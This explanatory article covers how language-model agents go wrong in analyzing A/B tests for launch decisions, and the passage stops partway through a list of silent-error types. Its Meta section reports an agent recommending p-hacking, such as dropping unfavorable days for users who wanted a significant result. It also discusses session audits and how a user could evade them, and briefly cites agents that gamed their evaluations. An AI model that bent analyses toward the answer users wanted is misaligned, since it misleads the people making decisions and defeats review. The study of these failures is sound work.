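# How language models go wrong when they analyze A/B tests for product launches

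## How an online experiment leads to a launch decision, and where a language model comes in

An online controlled experiment, or A/B test, measures how a change to a website or app affects what users do. The company randomly assigns users to a control group, which sees the existing version, or a treatment group, which sees the changed one, and compares what the two groups do. It uses the result to make a launch decision, which is whether to release the change to everyone, drop it, or test further. Companies such as Airbnb, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Netflix run thousands to tens of thousands of these tests a year, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's (2020) handbook on the method.

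Analyzing so many tests takes skilled analysts a lot of time, and companies have begun to hand parts of the work to agents. An agent is a language model that can run code, query data and call tools over several steps, using the result of each step to choose the next. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that fetches, checks and diagnoses results but leaves the launch decision to people. An agent can reach a wrong conclusion that looks just like a right one. Where such errors can happen depends on how the test works.

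### Random assignment and the choice of metrics

Random assignment lets a company treat a difference between the groups as an effect of the change. Without it, comparisons easily mislead. For example, Microsoft Office 365 subscribers who see more error messages and crashes are less likely to cancel, because heavy users run into more errors and also cancel less often. Random assignment puts about the same proportion of heavy users in each group, and does the same for every other kind of user, including kinds that nobody thought to record. The assignment has to persist, so that returning users get the same version, and both groups have to run at the same time, so that a holiday or an outage affects them equally.

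Before the test starts, the team picks a primary metric, the one measure on which it will base the launch decision. For a shop, this might be the share of users who buy something. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, call it the overall evaluation criterion. They want it to be measurable within a couple of weeks but still predict long-term goals. Profit is a poor choice because a price rise lifts it at once but may drive customers away later.

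Guardrail metrics are measures that must not get worse, such as crashes or page load time. Microsoft's search engine Bing once tested a feature that let advertisers add extra links to their ads. Revenue rose, but pages loaded more slowly and measures of user engagement fell, probably because the ads took up more vertical space. The team offset the extra space by showing fewer ads per query, and the feature still earned tens of millions of dollars a year, with no net effect on users. An analyst who looked only at revenue would have recommended the first version.

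### The arithmetic of one test

Suppose an online shop tests a new checkout page. In the control group, 5,000 of 100,000 users buy something (5.0%), compared with 5,200 of 100,000 in the treatment group (5.2%). The difference is 0.2 percentage points, a relative increase of 4%. Two groups of this size would rarely match exactly even if both saw the same page, so the analyst must estimate how large a difference chance alone tends to produce.

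The calculation begins with the null hypothesis, the assumption that the change has no effect. Each user either buys or does not. If the probability of buying is p, this yes-or-no outcome has a variance of p(1 − p), and the share of buyers among n independent users has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. For the difference between two independent shares, the variances add up. Under the null hypothesis both groups have the same p, so the best estimate of it comes from pooling them, as a statistics course page, Emory University's *Hypothesis Tests for Proportions (Two Samples)*, explains. Here the pooled share is 10,200 out of 200,000, or 5.1%. The standard error, roughly the typical size of a chance difference, is the square root of the summed variance:

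√(0.051 × 0.949 × (1/100,000 + 1/100,000)) ≈ 0.000984, or about 0.098 percentage points.

The observed difference is 0.2 / 0.0984 ≈ 2.03 standard errors, a number statisticians call z. In samples this large, chance differences closely follow a normal distribution, in which about 4.2% of values lie at least 2.03 standard errors from zero in either direction. So the p-value is about 0.042. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, define the p-value as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming that the null hypothesis and all the other modeling assumptions are true. Many people, including some who have written books on A/B testing, mistake it for the probability that the result is a fluke. That probability is called the false positive risk, and it also depends on how often changes of this kind work.

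By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The shop's result narrowly meets this threshold, but a business can set a different one. Kohavi (2024), in *The Imperfections of A/B Testing*, recalls that Airbnb's search team lowered the threshold to 0.01. At that level, the shop's result for the new checkout page would not be significant.

A confidence interval is more informative. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed difference, here from about 0.007 to 0.393 percentage points. If the shop repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true effect. The data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to an increase of almost 8% in the number of buyers.

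Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists, and teams commonly plan for 80%. A result is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of results to reach that threshold, the true effect has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The minimum detectable effect, the smallest effect the test can detect with 80% power, is therefore about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.28 percentage points for the shop. If the true effect were 0.2 points, only about half of tests this size would detect it.

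To detect a change of 0.2 percentage points with 80% power, a shop could use the rule of thumb that Kohavi and colleagues give, which is 16 times the variance divided by the square of the effect. The shop would need 16 × 0.0475 / 0.002², or 190,000 users per group. Because the effect is squared, smaller effects take many more users to detect. Kohavi calculates that a team that aims to detect a 0.5% change instead of a 0.2% change needs about a sixth of the users and can finish in ten days instead of two months. A small test can easily miss a small effect, so a nonsignificant result from one is weak evidence that the change does nothing.

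All of this requires only the number of buyers in each group and the group sizes, so a language model that can run code can calculate it easily. But the p-value of 0.042 is valid only if the assignment was random, the logs record every buyer exactly once, and the team chose this metric and this test beforehand. The formula can't be used to check any of these conditions.

### From raw logs to the launch

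The four numbers are computed from logs, the product's records of which version each user saw and what they did next. Seven steps lead from the logs to a launch. In each step, an agent can write its own code, usually in Python or the database language SQL, or call a fixed tool, a program that engineers have already written and tested and that accepts only a few settings. Writing its own code lets the agent handle questions nobody foresaw. A fixed tool computes a metric the same way every time, but the agent still chooses the tool, the metric and the dates.

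1. Check the assignment. The analyst compares the group sizes with the planned split and looks for users who saw both versions. If the sizes are further off than chance allows, something has probably gone wrong in assigning or recording users, and the groups may no longer be comparable. Kohavi and Longbotham want the platform to hide all results if the p-value for the split is very low, for instance below 0.001. An agent can run this check with a single call. It can also leave the check out, and every later step will still run.

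2. Join the exposure log, which records who saw which version, to the outcome log, which records purchases and other actions. This step settles whom the analysis counts. Automated visitors (bots) have to go. If the change concerns a page that only 10% of visitors reach, the analyst should compare just the users who could have noticed a difference, since the rest add noise. Agents often write this query themselves, and it is easy to get wrong. A user who visited three times may have three rows in the exposure log, and a careless join then counts each of that user's purchases three times.

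3. Compute the metrics. Revenue per user, revenue per session and revenue per purchaser are different metrics, and a request for "revenue" could mean any of them. An agent either picks a ready-made definition from the company's catalog or writes a formula of its own.

4. Run the test. The calculation for the shop works because the shop assigned users at random and also counted users. Several sessions by one person are not independent of each other, so a metric per session needs another method for its standard error, such as bootstrapping, which estimates the error by resampling the data. A fixed tool can have the right method built in. An agent that writes its own code has to know that the problem exists.

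5. Look at segments, meaning subgroups such as countries, devices or browsers. A new script may work in most browsers and break the site in an old one, and the overall average can hide this. But each further segment is another chance for luck to produce a significant difference. An agent can compute a hundred of them in minutes, and then it chooses which to show.

6. Write the summary. A platform may compute hundreds of metrics for one test, and few of them fit on a page. Kohavi and Longbotham observe that people who see a surprisingly good result tend to build a story around it, and that they go looking for flaws when the result is surprisingly bad. An agent that drafts the summary has the same kind of latitude. "Purchases rose 4% (p = 0.042)" and "purchases rose by somewhere between almost nothing and 8%" describe the same data.

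7. Decide. Here an agent may recommend a launch, or its summary may amount to a recommendation without containing the word.

Some companies write down in advance how results turn into decisions. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the decision rule that Spotify uses to produce a "shipping recommendation". At least one success metric has to improve significantly, and every guardrail metric has to pass a non-inferiority test. To pass, the team must be able to reject the null hypothesis that the metric has fallen by at least a margin fixed beforehand. Further tests look for deterioration in any metric and for faults in the experiment itself, such as wrong group sizes. In one of the paper's examples, a change is meant to increase the minutes of music that people play, and minutes of podcasts serve as the guardrail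 in case people play more music at the expense of podcasts.

An agent can apply a rule like this mechanically. Without a rule, it has to weigh the metrics itself, and no statistical test covers that judgment. Schultzberg and colleagues find that the reasoning behind such decisions is seldom transparent and often differs from team to team. Kohavi, Tang and Xu recommend also considering information outside the test data, including surveys and the cost of maintaining the new code. The value of a gain also depends on the company's revenue. Kohavi estimates that a 0.2% increase in revenue is worth about $12 million a year to Bing but only $10,000 to a startup with revenue of $5 million.

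### Silent errors

When a query names a column that does not exist, the database returns an error message. Someone fixes the query, and the launch is delayed by an hour or a day. A silent error is a wrong result that looks normal. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such errors with exceptions and missing files, because after a silent error the computation continues and later steps use the wrong result. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives examples that could occur in any of the middle steps above. A query runs without an error message but groups the data by the wrong key, or an agent's explanation describes excluding trial accounts although the query it ran includes them.

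In the shop's test, if the treatment group had 5,190 buyers instead of 5,200, the p-value would rise from 0.042 to 0.053 and the result would no longer be significant. Failing to filter out ten employees who made test purchases on the new checkout page would therefore be enough to change the verdict, and the error wouldn't be visible in the report.

People are more likely to catch large errors, because large effects are rare. In 2012 a developer at Bing tested longer ad headlines. Within hours an alert went off because revenue was too high, which usually points to a bug such as logging each payment twice. But the gain was real, at 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. Most gains that large are not. Kohavi writes that his team at Microsoft investigated every improvement above 5% and found something wrong about 90% of the time. A 4% gain like the shop's would have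 fallen below that threshold.

After the launch, the error is harder to find because every user has the new version and there is no control group to compare with. Any harm shows up only as a change in total sales, mixed with the effects of the season, advertising and other changes that month. Kohavi cites an analysis of 1,450 experiments in which the largest improvement in the success-rate metric was 0.28%, too small to see in a graph of the metric over time. Harm of that size would be just as hard to see. If an unnoticed error leads the company to drop a good change, the mistake is even less likely to be discovered, because the company stops collecting data on that change.

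## Meta's experiment agent: what users asked for and what went wrong

Meta's agent for A/B tests is called the ABTest Agent. Employees can chat with it or save a request that runs on a schedule. Daley and colleagues, who built and operate the agent, described it and several ways it went wrong in a paper for the 2026 Conference on Digital Experimentation at MIT.

A language model's answers to the same request can vary, and they are sometimes made up. The team accepted this and restricted the model to choosing which procedures to run and in what order. Ordinary program code, which always gives the same output for the same input, computes every number in the agent's reports.

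### Skills, tools and documents

The agent has 97 skills, which are written instructions for combining several tools to reach a goal. The model loads a skill when a request calls for it. Of the 97 skills, 52 are for establishing or restoring trust in a result. Of these, 17 concern statistical validity, 14 the causes of odd results, 9 the assignment of users to groups, 6 whether the data are ready, and 6 incidents such as outages. Only 12 skills are for fetching and analyzing results.

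At first, the model wrote Python code to call Meta's data services. This was slow, and mistakes in a call appeared only when the code ran. The team now gives the model fixed command-line tools, which check each request before running it and return results in a standard format. The team accepted that these tools rule out some unusual analyses in order to make the common ones reliable.

The model can still write its own code for specialized work. When someone asked about a metric that was behaving strangely, no skill covered the problem, so the agent wrote queries against the source tables. Within ten minutes, it found that the metric counted some data twice on days when experiment versions rotated. Daley and colleagues think the investigation would otherwise have stayed open for a day. But queries the model writes itself don't go through the fixed tools' checks, so they can contain the same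 kind of mistake.

The agent searches a knowledge base to answer questions about what a metric means. Large companies accumulate documents that are out of date or contradict each other, so the team includes only material that its experimentation experts have vetted. Daley and colleagues report that the agent's answers improved when it had less to read, but they give no figures.

### A morning report, step by step

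Suppose a team schedules a daily report on how its experiment is going and whether anything looks unusual. The model loads the skill for results. Following the skill's instructions, it first checks which dates have data and then requests results for exactly those dates. The tools skip dates that the platform has excluded and reject dates outside the experiment's lifetime before returning any results.

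The model then runs a data-integrity check, which retrieves verdicts that other code has already computed about the experiment's health. The model uses these verdicts to decide what to flag.

Finally, the model fills in a report template. The template tool raises an error if a section is missing or empty, or if a table or figure does not link to the output of an analysis tool. The model must fix the error before the tool releases the report. When the model wrote reports freely, their structure varied and their tables diverged from the evidence. Readers can easily miss an omission when every report looks different, especially when the agent runs unattended.

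The team compared templates with free-form writing for its three most-used kinds of report. With templates, matching sections from repeated requests were more alike, as measured by cosine similarity, a common score for how close two texts are. This is evidence that templates make reports more consistent, but reports that repeat the same mistake would also score high.

Some of these checks are stronger than others. Code enforces the rules on dates and templates, but the integrity check depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. Daley and colleagues mention no code that stops the model from skipping it. How well a model follows such instructions depends on what they ask for. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compared a conversational agent's behavior with its system prompt. Rules that anyone could check from the output, such as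 a limit on the length of replies, changed what the agent did. But it challenged participants in about 1% of its turns whether or not the prompt asked it to. An instruction to run the integrity check is more like the length limit, because running the check leaves a record, while deciding what counts as unusual is closer to the request to challenge participants. Engineers could guarantee that the check runs by having the tool withhold results until it has.

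### Correct numbers from the wrong query

A report can pass all of these checks and still be wrong. The template tool verifies that a table came from an analysis tool, but not that the model requested the right analysis. If the online shop wants to know whether its new checkout page raised revenue per user, but the model requests revenue per purchaser, the analysis tool will correctly calculate the wrong metric and the table will have a valid link. The model could also request data from only the first three days of the test, and the dates would still be valid. The template tool also doesn't check the sentences the model writes around the tables and figures.

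In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested which errors a program can catch by tracing numbers to their sources. Dong took 74 correct results from small scientific programs and made a faulty copy of each. In 49 of the copies, the report, the results file and the log of the run were inconsistent. In the other 25, all three contained the same wrong number. The tracing program flagged all 49 inconsistent copies and none of the 25 consistent ones.

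Dong also had a language model read the same material. It flagged 23 of the 25 consistent errors, usually by working out the answer from the code. It also objected to 12 of the 74 correct results, though in 8 of them it had found a real flaw in how Dong had prepared the material. So a second model can catch errors that tracing misses, but it also raises some false alarms.

Meta's template makes it hard for the model to put an invented number in a table, because each table has to come from a tool. But if the model chose the wrong metric, the results would be consistently wrong, as in Dong's 25 cases. To catch this error, a reviewer has to compare the tool call with the team's question.

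### What employees asked for

The team's early goals included automating launch decisions and building an agent that would invent hypotheses and treatments, but most users wanted something simpler. Fetching results made up 45% of requests, diagnostic and health checks 20%, questions about metrics 15%, exporting data 8%, troubleshooting 7% and conceptual questions 5%. Daley and colleagues do not give the total number of requests.

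Most of the team's engineering work therefore went into skills for establishing trust, while users mostly asked for the numbers. Daley and colleagues do not consider this a mistake, since those skills make a number worth acting on. But many users depend on checks they didn't ask for. If the groups in the checkout test were the wrong size, a manager who asks only for the result won't find out unless the agent checks without being asked.

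### Instructions that the agent never loaded

The model gets a skill's full instructions only if it loads that skill. If it doesn't, it never follows them, and no error message appears. Daley and colleagues call this a weakness of their design and say it is hard to measure, so they have no estimate of how often it happens.

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) measured this in *Lost in Implicit Routing*. They gave three models 82 tasks, mostly unrelated to A/B testing, along with the skills each task needed. The agents loaded 73.6% of the needed skills. After the researchers added 100 irrelevant skills to the library, the agents loaded only 53.3%, and the share of runs in which they loaded no skills rose from 9.3% to 27.3%.

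This would not have been visible in the finished work. The agents often managed without the skills, so the share of tasks they solved in at least one of three attempts barely fell, from 51.6% to 49.4%. When the models only had to choose skills, they picked 73.9% of the needed ones, even with 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library. Liu and colleagues recommend that systems with around a hundred skills select them in a separate step before the work begins, and that operators track which skills get loaded. Meta's library is about that size, but its skills all concern experiments and Meta may use a stronger model, so its agent could miss more or fewer skills than the agents tested.

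An agent may also load a skill and then not follow it. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 177 tasks, each in two agent programs, Claude Code and Codex. The three strongest models loaded the right skill in 84% to 97% of tasks, but after loading it they scored only 0.49 to 0.64 out of 1 for carrying out its steps. Agents that followed a skill poorly completed less of the task than agents with no skills. In an A/B test, an agent could load the skill for checking how users were assigned to groups, carry out half of it and report that the groups look fine.

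### Answers without a template

The team also connected the agent to a question-and-answer forum, where it drafted first replies with no template to fill in and no tool output to cite. The share of answers that a language model judged correct "dropped meaningfully".

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the template's requirements, though Daley and colleagues call it the clearest evidence that those requirements make the agent reliable. People may ask harder or vaguer questions in a forum than when they want a report, and such questions could lower the score even with a template. A fair test would give the agent the same questions with and without the template. It is also hard to say how much the requirements contribute without knowing the size of the drop.

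### Help with p-hacking

Daley and colleagues report that in "a number of sessions" the agent recommended p-hacking, choosing data, metrics or methods because they give a significant result. For example, it suggested removing days with unfavorable results. Some users had asked it to find a period in which their change looked good, or to justify leaving out an inconvenient date, and they occasionally succeeded. The team compares this with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear.

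Leaving out a single day can make the result of the shop's checkout test significant. Suppose the test ran for ten days, with 10,000 new users in each group every day, and ended with 5,000 buyers in the control group and 5,180 in the treatment group. The p-value is 0.067, which is not significant. On the worst day for the new page, the treatment group had 490 buyers and the control group had 520. Without that day, the treatment group has 4,690 buyers and the control group has 4,480, out of 90,000 users each, and the p-value falls to 0.024.

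That day's low result could be due to chance. Among ten days that differ only by chance, the worst is typically about this far below the average. If the new page had no effect, an analyst who always left out its worst day would find a significant improvement in 6% to 7% of tests, compared with 2.5% if all ten days were included. The usual false positive rate is 5%, but half of those false positives look like losses.

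The agent's fixed tools offer little protection here, because both p-values are correct for the dates used. A tool also cannot forbid all exclusions, because Meta's platform excludes some dates itself, and a day on which logging failed for both groups may need to be excluded. Excluding a day is p-hacking when someone chooses it because of its effect on the result.

People did this long before they had agents, but it took an analyst hours. Now, as Daley and colleagues point out, they can get results for a new metric, subgroup or time window in seconds with a single request.

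Their account shows that an agent in everyday use at a large company recommended p-hacking to people running real experiments. They don't give the number of sessions in which this happened or the total number of sessions, so the account doesn't show how common it is. They also don't report whether any team launched a change because of such a recommendation. Controlled studies that pressure agents to reach a particular result are better evidence of how often agents comply.

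### The audit of finished sessions

The team responded by auditing sessions after they end. The audit checks users' requests and the agent's proposals for three practices: searching across metrics or time windows for a significant result, adding exclusions after someone has seen the results, and extending a running experiment after someone has seen the results. Such an extension raises the false positive rate of a test designed for a fixed duration.

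The audit distinguishes exploratory from confirmatory analysis. Exploratory analysis is a search for explanations and new ideas in any part of the data. For example, an engineer trying to find out why a metric jumped can examine every country and every day. Confirmatory analysis tests a claim the team chose beforehand. A launch decision should rest only on confirmatory analysis, using the metrics, success criteria and duration the team fixed before the experiment began. If exploration suggests that the new checkout page works especially well on phones, the shop can run another test to confirm it, but it shouldn't launch based on the exploratory finding.

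A session contains evidence that the final report lacks. If the agent tried twelve time windows and reported one, the report may show one correctly computed table, while the session shows all twelve. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) found a similar difference in an audit of AI systems that carry out research and write papers about it. A language model checked their work for flaws such as reporting only the experiments that turned out well. It was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

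Daley and colleagues don't report how many p-hacking sessions their audit catches or how often it flags innocent ones. They also don't say whether people or a language model read the sessions. If a model does, false alarms could be a serious problem. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models that were asked to review statistical claims criticized every valid claim they saw. An auditor like that would be useless, because it would flag all the legitimate debugging along with every case of p-hacking.

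Meta could measure both rates by giving the auditor sessions whose status is known. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes such a test for a model that audits other agents' work. Auditors from three model families reliably detected the cheating in five sessions where agents had gamed their evaluation, and they flagged none of 40 other sessions. But that cheating was conspicuous, and it would be harder to detect an agent that removed one bad day from the data and gave a plausible reason.

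The audit is also limited because it examines only finished sessions. Unless the company delays the launch until the audit is done, a team could launch its change before anyone reads the session behind it. A user could also spread a search over several sessions and ask for one time window in each, so that an auditor who reads them separately would see only ordinary requests for results. To recognize the search, the auditor would need to collect every session about the same experiment and compare the analyses with a plan written before the test began. If the shop never recorded that its test would run for ten days and that the analysis would include all of them, the auditor can't tell that a nine-day analysis departs from the plan.

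## The MSN carousel test: when the groups are the wrong size

The platform always records the share of users planned for each group, even if the team never writes down how long the test will run or which days will count. When the actual shares differ from the planned ones by more than chance would explain, the test has a sample ratio mismatch (SRM). Often some users are missing from one group, which can badly distort the result, as a test at Microsoft shows.

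The homepage of MSN, Microsoft's news site, had a carousel of 12 large images. A team tested a version with 16, expecting people to use the page more. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) reports that engagement fell significantly instead. The treatment group also had fewer users than planned.

The cause was a filter that removed bots from the data, based partly on how many different actions a visitor took. The longer carousel made some people so active that the filter classified them as bots. The treatment group therefore lost some of its most active users, which lowered its average. After engineers adjusted the filter, the mismatch disappeared and the experiment showed a large increase in engagement.

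Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*, a 2020 blog post, adds that the logs recorded users' actions correctly and that the test was large enough to detect very small changes. More users would not have helped, because the filter would have kept removing the same kind of person. Neither account gives the number of missing users or the size of the effect.

The team also had reason to be suspicious because related tests had led it to expect a gain. If the filter had instead removed the least active users, the test would have appeared to show the gain the team hoped for, and only the group sizes would have revealed a problem.

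### Testing the split

The usual check is a chi-squared test. For each group, the analyst takes the difference between the observed and expected number of users, squares it and divides by the expected number, then adds up the results. Suppose the online shop planned an even split for its checkout test, and the data contain 100,000 control users and 98,200 treatment users. The total is 198,200, so each group should have about 99,100, and each is off by 900:

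900² / 99,100 + 900² / 99,100 ≈ 16.3.

With two groups, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom if the assignment and the data are sound. The p-value is about 0.00005, so chance alone would produce a mismatch this large about once in 19,000 tests.

The two groups are close in size, at 50.5% and 49.5% of users. Whether chance could explain the difference depends on the number of users, because the same split can be normal in a small test and nearly impossible in a large one. Spotify's *What is a Sample Ratio Mismatch?* gives the example of a planned even split that comes out at 51.2% to 48.8%. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven 45% of the time with 1,000 users, but practically never with 200,000.

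Microsoft flags a test only if the p-value for the split is below 0.0005. The threshold is strict because the company runs the check on every experiment and a failure delays the results. If a company ran 10,000 sound tests a year, a threshold of 0.05 would cause about 500 false alarms, while a threshold of 0.0005 would cause about five. Microsoft finds that real mismatches usually have p-values far below the threshold, so it still catches most of them.

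Daily checks need a further adjustment, because repeating an ordinary chi-squared test raises the chance of a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) presents a sequential test, which remains valid under continuous monitoring. The analytics company Amplitude also uses a sequential test, with a threshold of 0.01, according to its *Sample Ratio Mismatch*.

### How missing users change the verdict

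Suppose 5,000 of the shop's 100,000 control users bought something, and 5,106 of the 98,200 treatment users did. The rates are 5.0% and 5.2%, and the p-value is about 0.04, so the new checkout page seems to increase purchases. But perhaps the page loaded slowly and 1,800 people left before the shop could log their visit. If none of them bought anything, the treatment group really had 5,106 buyers out of 100,000. The p-value is then about 0.28, which is not good evidence of an improvement.

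lukasvermeer.nl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a real test with this problem. The control group had 9,463 users, of whom 2.48% converted (took the action the company wanted), and the treatment group had 7,681 users, of whom 2.51% converted. The new version took about five seconds longer to load, which interfered with tracking. If the 1,782 missing users left without converting, the true rate for the new version was 2.04%, or 18% below the control group's.

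The MSN error went in the other direction, and the shop could make it too. Suppose the data show 4,700 buyers among the 98,200 treatment users. That is 4.8%, significantly worse than the control group's 5.0% (p ≈ 0.03). Now suppose a bot filter had removed 1,800 very active customers, fewer than 2% of the group, and 500 of them bought something. With them included, the treatment group has 5,200 buyers out of 100,000, and the new page is significantly better (p ≈ 0.04).

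Deleting 1,800 control users at random, so that both groups have 98,200, wouldn't remove the bias. The control group's rate would stay at about 5.0%, so the difference between the groups would hardly change. Giving each treatment user slightly more weight wouldn't change the rates either. Both methods balance the group sizes, but the bias comes from which users are missing. Deleting users would also make the error harder to find, because the remaining data would pass the chi-squared test.

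It is more honest to calculate how much the missing users could matter, assuming first that none of them bought anything and then that all of them did. In the bot filter example, this puts the treatment group's rate between 4.7% and 6.5%, so the new page could be worse than the old one or much better. According to lukasvermeer.nl, such bounds are often too wide to help with a decision. They also depend on a guess about how many users are missing. Usually the only real remedy is to find out why users are missing and fix the cause.

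### Where users go missing

SRMs are common even at companies that have worked for years to prevent them. About 6% of Microsoft's experiments had one in the year its researchers examined. At LinkedIn, the figure was once about 10% for triggered experiments, which count only users who meet some condition, such as reaching a certain page. Companies with less experience may have more SRMs.

*Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments* (2019), which draws on tests of more than 25 products at four companies, compares an SRM to a fever, a symptom that many illnesses share. The researchers classify the causes by the stage at which they occur, and lukasvermeer.nl's *Taxonomy Of Causes* gives examples:

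- Assignment. A platform divided users at random into 1,000 buckets, and a bug gave the control group one bucket too few. This was mostly harmless, because the smaller group was still a random sample.
- Execution. If a new version is slow or crashes, some users leave before the product logs their visit. A faster version can have the opposite effect and add users to the data.
- Log processing. The MSN bot filter belongs here, and so do incorrect joins between logs.
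- Analysis. The analyst keeps only some of the users, and the condition for keeping them depends on the change.

People can also interfere with a running test. For example, users may share a link that lets others choose the version with a discount.

The bot filter and the faulty analysis condition both select users by their behavior after assignment, which the change can influence. A filter that uses only information from before assignment, such as a user's purchases in the previous month, doesn't have this problem, because the change can't have affected that information.

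Only some filters on later behavior are safe. Suppose the shop adds a coupon code field to its checkout page. An analyst who keeps only users who saw the field will have almost nobody in the control group, because the old page has no such field. Microsoft recommends a broader condition, such as visiting that part of the site. The shop could keep everyone who reached the checkout page, because the field can't affect who gets there.

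The same problem arises with segments. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a test of a new ranking algorithm at Bing that had no effect on sessions per user. But when analysts split users by whether they had seen a certain kind of extra link, sessions per user appeared to rise significantly in both segments. The new algorithm had changed who saw the links. Users who no longer saw them were less active than the rest of their old segment but more active than the rest of their new one, so their move raised both averages. A chi-squared test on each segment revealed the mismatch in group sizes.

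### What the test cannot detect

A loss of users can distort an experiment's result even when it is too small for the test of group sizes to detect. Suppose the treatment group loses 500 very active customers, 140 of whom bought something. The control group now has 100,000 users and the treatment group has 99,500, a difference that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.26). But the treatment group's buyers fall from 5,200 to 5,060, and its gain over the control group is no longer statistically significant.

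The test also misses equal losses of different users. Suppose the new checkout page crashes on old phones and removes 1,000 people from the treatment group, while a logging fault removes 1,000 desktop users from the control group. Both groups are left with 99,000 users, so the split looks perfect. But if desktop users buy more often, the control group has lost more buyers, and the new page will look better than it is. Running the test separately for each type of device could reveal both losses.

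Even if every user is present, a metric may count different things in each group. In another MSN test, homepage links opened in a new tab for the treatment group, and the homepage's average load time rose by 8.3%, although the page had not become slower. In the control group, people returned to the homepage with the back button, which reloaded it quickly from the browser's memory. In the treatment group, the homepage was still open in its old tab, so these fast reloads didn't happen. The treatment group had 7.8% fewer page loads. A check that counts only users can't detect this difference, so an analyst also has to compare the number of page loads.

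Finally, a change can break the page without removing anyone from the data. According to the documentation of ABTestly, a testing platform, its SRM check can't detect this because the platform records each user before the new version's code runs. The shop would have to rely on guardrail metrics such as errors and completed purchases.

### How an agent could miss or cause a mismatch

No published study appears to have measured how often language models overlook an SRM or cause one. Either could happen because of how agents get and process data.

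An agent that receives only the rates, 5.0% and 5.2%, can't test the split. An agent that also has the group sizes may still skip the test unless a tool or an instruction requires it, as Meta's system prompt does. It may also notice that the groups differ in size but dismiss the difference, for example by calling a split of 50.5% to 49.5% "approximately even".

An agent can cause a mismatch when it writes its own query. If asked to clean the data, it might remove users with more than 200 actions in a day, which would repeat the MSN error. The platform's check would miss this if it ran before the agent applied the filter. The agent could then correctly report that the experiment passed its SRM check, even though the filtered groups would fail it.

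Agents have lost data in other kinds of analysis. *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data agents, includes a case in which an agent left out two required data sources, analyzed 9,073 records instead of 11,838, and based its later calculations on this biased sample. This case doesn't show how often agents bias a comparison between two groups.

The closest test of whether models can reason about missing cases is a game. In the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald advised the US military to put armor where returning planes had the least damage, because planes hit there had not come back. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models a similar problem. Each model designed drones and saw damage only on those that survived. In some scenarios, working antennas gave off signals that attracted enemies, so most surviving drones had broken antennas. Looking only at the survivors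 could suggest, wrongly, that antennas needed more protection.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached a survival rate of 68%, compared with 78% to 85% for the best possible designs. The models' written explanations earned credit for causal reasoning in only 5% to 7% of sessions, and models that found a good design often couldn't explain why it worked. Newer models may do better. The game is harder than detecting an SRM, which takes one line of arithmetic once the counts are available. It is more relevant to the next step, when an agent knows users are missing and has to work out which ones and why.

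### A check computed with the results

Because the arithmetic is fixed, ordinary code can do it every time and print it at the top of the readout, the page that reports the result. For the shop, the block might look like this:

| Stage | Control users | Treatment users | p-value for the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 104,060 | 103,990 | 0.88 |
| After the bot filter | 100,000 | 98,200 | 0.00005 |

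The first row shows that the assignment worked, and the second shows that the bot filter removed many more treatment users than control users. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend a similar count for any method that removes or caps extreme values. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) recommends testing the split at each step between assigning users and showing them the change. The last row must count the same users as the reported metrics, after applying any filter the agent added.

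A model could do the same check if asked, but code is more dependable for a known fault. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) compared the two on medical prediction models with planted flaws. The language model checked each of 24 flawed models three times and found the flaw in 69 of the 72 runs, while a fixed script found all 24 flaws. The script's score is unsurprising because the researchers built it to find such flaws, but a company can also build a script to find SRMs. Code can also catch some faulty joins. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), a simple limit on row growth caught a join that had produced 260 times too many rows without an error message.

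A warning in the readout is still easy to ignore, and an agent that summarizes the page may leave it out. Microsoft withholds the results until the experiment passes the SRM test, as Kohavi and Longbotham advise. This prevents an agent from reporting the results before then or arguing that the mismatch is unimportant.

The agent can then help find the cause. Microsoft's diagnostic tool checks whether the mismatch affects only some segments, whether it disappears when the analysis includes all assigned users, and whether it was there from the start. An agent could run these comparisons in minutes. But it shouldn't adjust a filter until the split passes, because a filter can produce equal groups and still remove the wrong people. The MSN engineers changed their filter only after they knew why it was removing real users. The shop should require its agent to name the cause and a person to confirm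 it before the platform releases the result.

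## Analyses that run without error and answer the wrong question

A sample ratio mismatch (SRM) check counts users, so it can detect missing users but not whether an agent counted the wrong purchases or divided by the wrong number. With either mistake, the query still runs and returns a wrong result with no error message.

Yan and colleagues measured how often data agents fail in this way. They ran DS-STAR, an agent that checks and revises its plan as it works, on 1,054 data analysis tasks from three public benchmarks. It scored zero on 580 tasks, and 405 of those failures (69.8%) were silent errors. Silent errors therefore occurred on 38% of all tasks, while only 8% ended with no result. The benchmarks cover fields from finance to archaeology, not product experiments in particular, and the agent ran on a cheap model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

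The researchers sorted the silent errors into five categories, each of which could occur in the shop's checkout test:

- Wrong scope or selection. The agent includes purchases from before the test.
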